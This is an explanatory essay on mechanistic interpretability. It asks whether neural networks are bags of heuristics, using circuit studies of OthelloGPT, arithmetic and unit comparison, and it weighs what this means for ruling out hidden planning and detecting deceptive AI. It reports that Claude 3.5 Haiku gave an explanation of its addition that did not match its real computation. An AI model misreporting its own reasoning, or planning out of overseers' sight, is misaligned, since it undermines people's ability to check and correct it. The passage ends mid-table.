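# Neural networks as collections of many small heuristics: what this means for reverse engineering them and for ruling out hidden planning

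## Reverse engineering, heuristics and the two conclusions in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly, trillions of times for a large language model, to make the model slightly better at predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can read out every parameter of the finished model and record the activity of every part. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, these figures do not explain the model's behaviour and are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt.

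The field's most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, which means explaining everything a network computes on all inputs. Many researchers hoped to find compact algorithms inside trained networks. Several studies instead found large numbers of heuristics, including in a model that plays the board game Othello and in language models doing arithmetic. A heuristic is a simple, local rule that is useful on some inputs but may be wrong on others.

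People have drawn two opposed conclusions from this: that nobody will ever fully reverse engineer such networks, and that a network of shallow rules has little room for hidden, coherent planning, so danger is easier to rule out. The question already affects research priorities. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up pursuing complete understanding in favor of more limited goals.

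### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how several such models solve short arithmetic problems, with "226 – 68 =" as the running example. Meta's 32-layer Llama3-8B receives this prompt as four tokens. A forward pass, which is one run from input to output, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token 158 should score highest.

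The model holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. This picture of the stream as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An informal guide, *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, describes both this picture and another, in which the stream holds a guess at the final output that each layer refines.

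The two kinds of parts that write to the channel are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. In the example, a few of them bring the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the answer has to appear. Neurons are grouped in blocks called MLPs. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current contents of the channel and adds a fixed pattern to the channel in proportion to that number. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is strongly active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and its pattern raises the scores of the number tokens in that range.

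A feature is a direction or pattern in this activity that stands for something, such as "the first number is even". A circuit is a subset of parts that together carry out a task. Here, the circuit is the heads that fetch the numbers and the neurons that make the right answer more likely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from more than a dozen institutions, reports that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron can't be assumed to stand for one feature. It also reports that attention heads and whole layers are no better as natural units for dividing up the network.

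A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features or rules than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs. A neuron that helps with subtraction isn't needed for that while the model writes a recipe, so it could serve some other rule. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a theoretical post on packing many small circuits into one network, applies the idea to computation as well as storage, so that the network performs more computations than it has neurons. But overlap causes interference, and an earlier version of the construction failed because the resulting small errors grew too large over several layers.

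To learn which parts matter, researchers interfere with them. Ablation means switching a part off, or replacing its activity with an average. In a related test, activation patching, Nikankin and colleagues recorded a part's activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and pasted it into the run on "226 – 68 =". If the scores then move from 158 towards 38, the part matters. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the network's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working:

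F = (C − N) / (W − N)

Each letter on the right stands for the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. W is this ratio in the whole model, C is the ratio when every part outside the circuit is set to its average, and N is the ratio when all parts are set to their averages. A circuit that does everything the model does has a faithfulness of 1. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations.

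### An algorithm and a bag of heuristics

A child who knows column subtraction works out 226 − 68 starting from the right. Because 6 is less than 8, the child borrows from the tens column and subtracts 8 from 16 to get 8. That leaves 1 in the tens column, so the child borrows again and subtracts 6 from 11 to get 5. The hundreds column has 1 left, so the answer is 158. The same few instructions work for numbers of any length, and anyone who knows them can predict what the procedure will do with numbers nobody has tried.

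A bag of heuristics reaches 158 by adding up the effects of many rules, with no single general procedure. Suppose one rule raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, another raises answers that end in 8, and a third raises answers between 140 and 160. Each is nearly useless alone, but together they favour 158, the only number whose score all three raise. The real rules are more numerous and less tidy, and each adds only a little to the score. Predicting the output for a new pair of numbers requires knowing which rules will fire and how strongly, and the answer may be wrong where the rules are weak.

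The distinction between a collection of heuristics and a general algorithm is not sharp, because any computation can be broken down into simple rules if the list is allowed to be long enough. A computer doing column subtraction, for example, consists entirely of logic gates. Calling a network a bag of heuristics is therefore informative only if it also means that no short, general procedure summarizes what the rules do together.

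### Why a fixed number of layers favours width

A network's layers run one after another, while the neurons within a layer run at the same time. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a measure from complexity theory to quantify how much of the computation must happen in sequence. They break it into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the steps in the longest chain where each operation must wait for the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*. A toy network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound rises from 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion, an increase of only 2.6 times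 for 27 times the parameters.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different count:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers at each position, and S the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 32 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens has a depth of about 2,500. Doubling d roughly quadruples the weights but adds only 128 steps, about 5 per cent, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Widening a model therefore adds capacity with little extra depth. A rule like "the answer lies between 150 and 180" can use that width well, because it takes one neuron and doesn't depend on the results of the other rules.

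*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) traced the limit to the design for parallel hardware that makes transformers practical to train. It proved that transformers working at limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems that enough parallel processors could solve in constant time. Still, a shallow network does not have to use a bag of heuristics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that circuits can add and multiply with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so a compact parallel algorithm for sums is possible, though whether training finds it is an empirical question.

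Language models can get around the limit by writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought. Each new token becomes input to the next forward pass, which allows another round of serial steps, and people can read the text. Some newer designs add serial steps without producing readable text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of words, so the unreadable depth is the depth of one pass times the number of rounds. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, multiply depth in a similar way. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model deeper than 17,000 steps and only slow growth over recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

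### Three goals under one word

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish some other practical goal. The first standard is much stricter than the second. A scale that circulated on the forum LessWrong in 2024 helps distinguish the goals between them.

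The most modest goal is to explain one forward pass, such as why the model answered 158 to a particular prompt. The explanation lists the active heuristics and what each contributed. The scale's author guessed that a pass involves between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of them, but admitted making up the figure. Even a perfect list for one pass may not be enough to predict what the model would do with another prompt.

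A larger goal is to explain a whole task, such as subtraction. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, which allows about half a million subtractions with no negative answers. A computer can run the model on all of them and compare the results with the explanation.

Full reverse engineering means knowing every heuristic in the network and how they combine on every task the model can do, including subtraction, recipes and computer code. Nobody can run the model on every possible input. Success at the smaller goals is some evidence that the methods work, but even if researchers explained a thousand tasks, they still wouldn't know what the model does outside them.

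### The two arguments

The pessimistic argument concerns only the largest of these goals:

1. Full reverse engineering must account for everything a network computes, on all inputs.
2. Large networks do much of their work with very many narrow, overlapping heuristics.
3. No description much shorter than the list of heuristics and their interactions captures what they do.
4. Superposition prevents researchers from separating the heuristics cleanly, so any list leaves a remainder.
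5. Nobody can compile and check a list of that length.
6. Therefore nobody can fully reverse engineer a large network.

Circuit studies are evidence about premise 2. Premise 3 is a stronger claim, because a researcher who finds many rules may have missed the pattern that unites them. Premises 4 and 5 describe present methods and human labour. Concluding "never" from either requires a further reason to think that better tools, or AI systems doing the work, would also fail.

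The hopeful argument appears in *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. A forward pass has a fixed, small serial depth.
2. Coherent planning, which represents future outcomes and selects actions across many situations in the service of one goal, needs long serial computation.
3. A forward pass therefore selects and runs shallow circuits, each too small to contain a plan.
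4. Any longer reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, where people can read it.
5. The number of shallow circuits is finite, and enough safety training can check them and weaken the harmful ones.
6. Therefore a model has little room for hidden planning, and developers can largely rule it out.

Premise 2 has some support from theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of choices with uncertain results. This limit applies to the hardest cases as problems grow, so such circuits might still make short plans or plan in familiar situations. For premise 5, the post offers a guess, which it calls extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits. It also concedes that long chains of thought weaken its case.

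The weakest step is from 3 to 6. A commenter on the post objected that harmless parts do not guarantee a harmless whole, because shallow circuits can combine into almost any behaviour, just as logic gates can combine into any program. Another pointed out that the text is not the model's only memory. Attention lets a later position directly use internal results from lower layers at earlier positions. This adds no serial depth, but it lets a model store information that never appears in the text.

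### Finding something and ruling it out

The claim "This neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180" is about one part of the network and one kind of input. Researchers can test it by giving the network subtraction problems with the neuron switched on and off and comparing the scores, and the result holds whatever the rest of the network does.

"This model contains no hidden planning" is a claim about every input, every part and every combination of parts. No number of clean cases can prove it, because a single counterexample would refute it. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 270 billion billion four-token prompts. Sampling can only bound the rate of hidden planning. If a million random prompts show none, the rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound holds only for prompts of the kind sampled.

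Nikankin and colleagues' high faithfulness score is reasonable evidence in a study of arithmetic, but it carries no information about planning elsewhere. They evaluated their circuit on 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly, and replaced the remaining parts with their averages over arithmetic prompts. A planning mechanism that is inactive during arithmetic is already at its average, so the circuit would score 0.96 whether or not the model had one. Switching off a suspect part to test it directly can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes models with several clusters of components that do the same job, and cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off.

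A complete list of features and heuristics would make it possible to check the universal claim item by item. If the pessimistic argument is right, there will be no such list, and the hopeful argument's premise about checking every circuit fails. The depth limit still holds for all prompts because it follows from the architecture. But it restricts only how long a hidden computation can be, not what it computes, and a few thousand steps may or may not be enough for a dangerous plan.

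Partial understanding of a model might suffice if the missing part were small enough. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asked whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. One commenter proposed running only the 99.9 per cent that researchers understand and discarding the rest. A reply pointed out that the understood part could itself include a long tail of heuristics that each make sense alone but have unknown effects in combination.

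Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field does not yet have them. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a detector misses deception, so a detector that flags nothing is weak evidence that a model is honest.

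## What circuit studies of trained models found

The main evidence that trained networks rely on heuristics comes from circuit studies of narrow tasks. The most detailed studies look at a board game and short sums. Each task has a short correct procedure, so researchers can compare the network's method with the one a programmer would write.

### A network that plays Othello

Othello is played on a board of 8 by 8 squares. A player must place each disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts the next move from a list of earlier moves such as "D3, C5", without being given the board or the rules.

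The model rarely picks an illegal move. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a legal prediction in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94 per cent. The rate falls to 98.67 per cent after a forced pass, which the list of moves does not show. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

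Earlier work had shown that the network first reconstructs the board and then derives the legal moves from it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, can classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. When researchers edit the activity so that the probe outputs a different board, the predicted moves change to fit that board. But nobody knew how the network carries out either step. In the summer of 2024, four researchers in a training program run by Nanda studied both steps and published an interim report.

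The rules found for the first step are tied to particular squares. For example, if a disc has just landed on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it. But the rule ignores the colour of the discs on B4 and C4, so it fires even when one of them has the wrong colour for a capture. The network then corrects those squares only in later layers, after other rules have outweighed the mistake. Describing this one rule and its circuit took ten pages.

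The second step was more regular. A move is legal if the board contains at least one suitable line, such as an empty square at G1, opposing discs on squares F1 and E1, and the player's own disc on D1. The researchers counted 1,036 such patterns. They then treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off and compared it with groups of patterns that make the same move legal. They measured the match with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the detector is on in every true case and off in all others. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons above this threshold covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 per cent when the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and groups could include patterns for different moves.

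Switching off these neurons one at a time had small effects. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5 per cent on average and changed the other squares by 0.03 per cent. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the move by 15 per cent on average, so the neurons there suppress moves. The researchers suspect that these neurons even out the probabilities, since a model trained on random play does best by giving every legal move the same probability. Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is also useful because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game.

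The four researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT is just a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which two of the four co-wrote, automated the search for such heuristics. The team fitted each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity by asking at most four yes-or-no questions about any given board. In layer 5, the trees predicted more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while replacing them with their average activity reduced it sharply.

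Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern to check whether the network lost that pattern specifically. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell by more than 90 per cent in 34 per cent of positions containing the pattern, compared with 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in the other two thirds of positions containing the pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and the team concluded that they had not found all the mechanisms involved.

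A 2025 analysis by Maar disputes part of the original account. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar found global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without using local rules. If that is right, the bag of heuristics describes the second step much better than the first.

Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues recount a finding by Vafa and others that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Its rules worked on games like those it was trained on but failed on slightly different ones, whereas the version trained on random play had learned from a far wider range of positions.

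### Arithmetic in language models

OthelloGPT performs only one task, and it may be large enough to store rules that a network with more tasks would not have room for. Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics in four general language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). Their circuit for Llama3-8B, which has a faithfulness of 0.96, consists of whole MLP blocks and a few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. They examined single neurons to find out what the circuit computes.

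When the model is given "226 – 68 =", neurons in the first layer encode numerical properties of each number. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy this information to the last position. A linear probe can read the answer there from layer 16 onwards, so the neurons that produce it must be in the upper half of the network.

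Those neurons fall into a few types. Some respond to a range, like the neuron for answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, such as an even first number, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Others respond to two equal numbers or, in division, to small sets of unrelated answers. Neurons that depend on both numbers tend to raise the scores of the matching answers directly, while those that depend on only one often pass a property on to later layers instead. For 226 − 68, many of these conditions hold, and together they favour 158.

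About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation, and the team could assign 91 per cent of them to at least one type of heuristic. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for an operation were important only for that operation.

The 91 per cent match rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest prompts overlapped by 60 per cent with those a heuristic predicts, and there were hundreds of heuristics it could match. The remainder rules alone offer 83 possibilities for each of the two numbers and another 83 for the answer. The ablations are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons matched to one type of heuristic, accuracy on prompts that meet the heuristic's condition fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95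 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy fell much further when they instead switched off neurons whose heuristics should apply to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The heuristics account explains mistakes less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable heuristics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because no rule covered certain sums. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was lower for the wrong ones, but only slightly. Even with the full list of heuristics, it would therefore still be hard to predict which sums Llama3-8B gets wrong. This matters more for the weaker models, since the main experiments used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Pythia-6.9B answered 4 per cent of subtractions correctly.

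The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism during training. They checked saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and those that remained at the final step already accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each stage.

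### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and described what they found as an algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock face with T hours, and the model adds two numbers by adding the angles of the hands. For 36 + 59, the hands on the circle of 10 are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, which is 5 on the dial, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, or 95. This circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but they are not, and neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help to separate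 95 from 94 and 96.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. With 1 per cent of the neurons working and the rest set to their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those working neurons with values calculated from their formula, the model kept about 75 per cent of that performance. They could not find the step that combines the angles, but they suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also allow that the clock may be one method among several.

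*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method of addition, found in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs and traced which features in the stand-in influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and has a stored entry for 6 and 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and its explanation did not match its own computation.

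*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the algorithmic and heuristic findings as opposing views. Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies that conflict most both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Those studies used different prompts. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums right with numbers below 100 and some added instructions, but only 23 per cent with bare prompts and numbers up to 300.

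Much of the conflict disappears when one compares what the neurons respond to. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when the answer is odd a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the circle with period 2. The range heuristics correspond to the path in Claude that estimates the answer's rough size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division, in which slowly varying features give the approximate size of the answer and quickly varying ones determine properties such as whether it is even.

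Researchers still dispute whether a short procedure summarizes the neurons' joint effect. The best evidence that one does comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months as a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating around the circle. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86 per cent.

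These 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on that group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the right remainder. Someone inspecting the neurons one by one would see 28 different rules, but describing them together takes only the six periods and the way the arrows add. At least for this step, the rules are much more orderly than the word "bag" suggests. The researchers did not explain how the model turns 14 into February, and the model often fails at that step. In tests on month questions that the model got wrong, it had computed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

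Nikankin and colleagues called the earlier findings about periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism. Their view is reasonable, since they studied four operations and the trigonometric account mainly covers addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J multiplies by 1.5 or divides by 5, the trigonometric formula captures less of what the model uses than a generic statistical summary of the same size does.

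One network may also contain several mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They found that slight changes in the set-up produced different algorithms, sometimes two in parallel. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is normal in language models. They say that an output comes from a coalition of mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that several coalitions may each be sufficient for a task without any one of them being necessary. That would explain why removing one type of heuristic lowers the score by 29 points rather than all 95. A researcher could therefore find a real mechanism and confirm it by experiment, yet miss others that contribute to the same task.

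### Comparing lengths and weights

A study from June 2026 extends the heuristic account to a task where the rules give wrong answers in a predictable way. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. A correct procedure can use this margin:

M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

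Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger if M is positive. In the example, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units contribute −2, so M is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models did well when M was far from zero and much worse near it. To find out why, the team fitted simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths close to the boundary, the exact margin explained 2 per cent of the variation in preference. Formulas based on both quantities converted to a common unit explained about 3 per cent. A formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent. The model behaves as if it weighs these two crude cues against each other, so it errs when they point in opposite directions and are nearly equally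 strong.

The team also changed the model's internal activity and found that it could steer the answers best through the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. This evidence is less decisive because the correct formula itself adds those two differences. The experiment supports the claim that the model handles numbers and units separately, but it cannot show that the model handles them crudely. The case for heuristics rests on the fitted formulas. Sasaki and colleagues say they compared a limited set of explanations and did not identify the underlying circuit.

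The model also uses very few heuristics here. Its procedure is faulty, but two comparisons and their weights describe most of its behaviour near the boundary. A set of heuristics can therefore be wrong on many inputs and still be easy to summarize.

### How much was explained, and at what price

All these tasks are very small compared with what a language model can do. The arithmetic prompts use numbers up to 300, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only 10,000 sums. Even so, each explanation is incomplete. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 of OthelloGPT do not fit a small decision tree well. The clock formula loses a quarter of the performance it is supposed to reproduce, and nobody has traced how the model combines the angles.

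Anthropic's work gives the best indication of how often circuit analysis succeeds on more varied prompts. Lindsey and colleagues applied their method to medical questions, translation and rhyming poems, and found signs of planning ahead in the poems. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, which they call "a biased sample", and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method analyzes a stand-in model with 30 million features that still does not fully reproduce the original. For each prompt, the researchers correct the difference with terms they cannot interpret, and they copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

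Finding satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts does not mean that the researchers understood a quarter of the model. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and an insight into one prompt may cover only one of the paths that lead to the answer. The figure is also from March 2025 and concerns one method on one model. Still, a well-resourced team reported it about its own tool and had little reason to understate its success.

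It is harder to say how the amount of work would grow with the number of tasks. If each task had its own heuristics, researchers would have to start again every time, and the 45 per cent of neurons that serve a single arithmetic operation are some evidence for this. But Llama-3.1-8B also uses its addition neurons for months, weekdays and hours. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the stored entry for 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts the minute at which an observation ends, and in citations, where it works out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Researchers can reuse what they learn about a shared part like this, so the total work may grow more slowly than the number of tasks, though nobody has measured by how much.

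### When many rules are one algorithm

The pessimistic argument assumes that no much shorter description captures what the rules do, and the Othello study shows how easily a list can mislead on this point. Its 1,036 patterns all follow from one sentence of the rules. In a line of *n* squares, a pattern is a choice of one empty square and one own disc with at least one square between them, which can be done in (n − 1)(n − 2) ways. The 16 rows and columns have 8 squares each and give 16 × 42 = 672 patterns. The diagonals give another 364, and the total is 1,036. (That includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can ever make a move legal.)

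A programmer would write this as a short loop over the squares and directions. A network that has to check everything at once cannot loop, so it needs a separate detector for each place where the pattern might occur. Someone who looked only at the detectors would see hundreds of unrelated local checks.

In circuit complexity, the theory of what networks of simple gates can compute, each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. The circuits in a family may have nothing in common. A family could store the answers to a problem that no program can solve, with each circuit holding the answers for its own length. Theorists call a family uniform if a single program can print the right circuit for any given length, and that program is then the algorithm, no matter how many gates it prints.

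Binary addition is a good example. A carry reaches a given place if both numbers have a 1 at some lower place and, at every place in between, at least one of them has a 1. For numbers with ten binary digits, this rule gives 55 separate conditions, such as "both numbers have a 1 in the second place and at least one has a 1 in the third, so carry into the fourth". A circuit can check all 55 at the same time instead of working from right to left as a child would, but one rule still generates all the conditions, for numbers of any length.

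OthelloGPT has only one board size, so the definition does not strictly apply to it. Still, a short program could print the legal-move patterns, and the same program would print 2,256 patterns for a 10 by 10 board. There is also evidence of shared structure in how the network represents the board. Linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions can be built from one set of vectors for the squares, another for the states, and a common way of combining them. The resulting probe was about as accurate with 58 per cent of the parameters, a modest saving, and using it to edit the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected.

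Other parts of the network are harder to describe this way. The program that prints the patterns doesn't specify which patterns share a neuron, how strongly each neuron acts, or how layer 7 evens out the results. It also doesn't produce the rule about A4. Unlike the conditions in the binary adder, which are never wrong when they fire, that rule is a guess that later layers sometimes have to correct.

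The network's design helps explain such guesses. Working out the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only 8 layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from the previous move, because the early layers at one position can't access what the late layers computed at an earlier one. It has to work from partly computed boards, so rules that are usually right may be close to the best a network of this shape can do. If so, the finding is stronger evidence about fitting a long calculation into few layers than about a general tendency of training to avoid algorithms.

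How much this weakens the pessimistic argument depends on what the explanation is for. The rules of Othello are enough to predict that OthelloGPT's next move will be legal, which is correct 99.94 per cent of the time. Full reverse engineering also has to explain the 34 positions where that prediction fails. That requires knowing the guesses, their strengths and how they interact, and nobody has found a short program that produces those.

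### Finding what is easy to find

The choice of tasks affects all of this evidence. Researchers study Othello and addition because they already know the rule the network should follow, which lets them recognize 1,036 patterns as one rule. Nobody has such a rule for judging whether an apology sounds sincere, so researchers studying the circuits for that task might find thousands of heuristics and be unable to tell whether a short description exists.

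These methods have biases. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns people can recognize, and that their models treat a number like 226 as one token. A model that reads 2, 2 and 6 separately might come closer to the school method, so the result may depend partly on how the text is split. A search that examines one neuron at a time will mostly find rules that fit into one neuron and will tend to miss an algorithm spread over many. Feucht and colleagues found the groups of adding neurons because they first located the directions that encode the sum and then looked for the neurons that write to them.

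The methods used in these studies bias the results in different directions. Looking at single neurons makes a network seem more like a bag of heuristics than it is. Choosing tasks with a known rule has the opposite effect, because ordinary language may contain far more exceptions than a board game does. Studying only correct answers hides the inputs on which a heuristic and an algorithm would differ most. The studies show that narrow rules exist and affect the answers in these tasks, but not what share of a large model works this way, because nobody has taken a representative sample of such a model's behaviour.

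## What a complete explanation costs: formal results and tiny models

The circuit studies all stop short of a complete explanation. It is hard to say how far short, because each team set its own standard of success. A stricter test measures how much someone could deduce about a network's performance from the explanation, and how much computation the deduction would take. Researchers have applied this test to networks with ten to about 8,000 parameters. Complete explanations were still hard to get, even though the largest of these networks is roughly a million times smaller than Llama3-8B.

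### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

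The attention head gives each number in the list a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. In the list 12, 40, 7, 38, the number 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much weight as 38, and the other two get almost none. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so 40 contributes the most to the output.

The team used this explanation to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least *b* per cent of inputs". Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. At one extreme, a computer can run the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. At the other, a proof of no length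 shows that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
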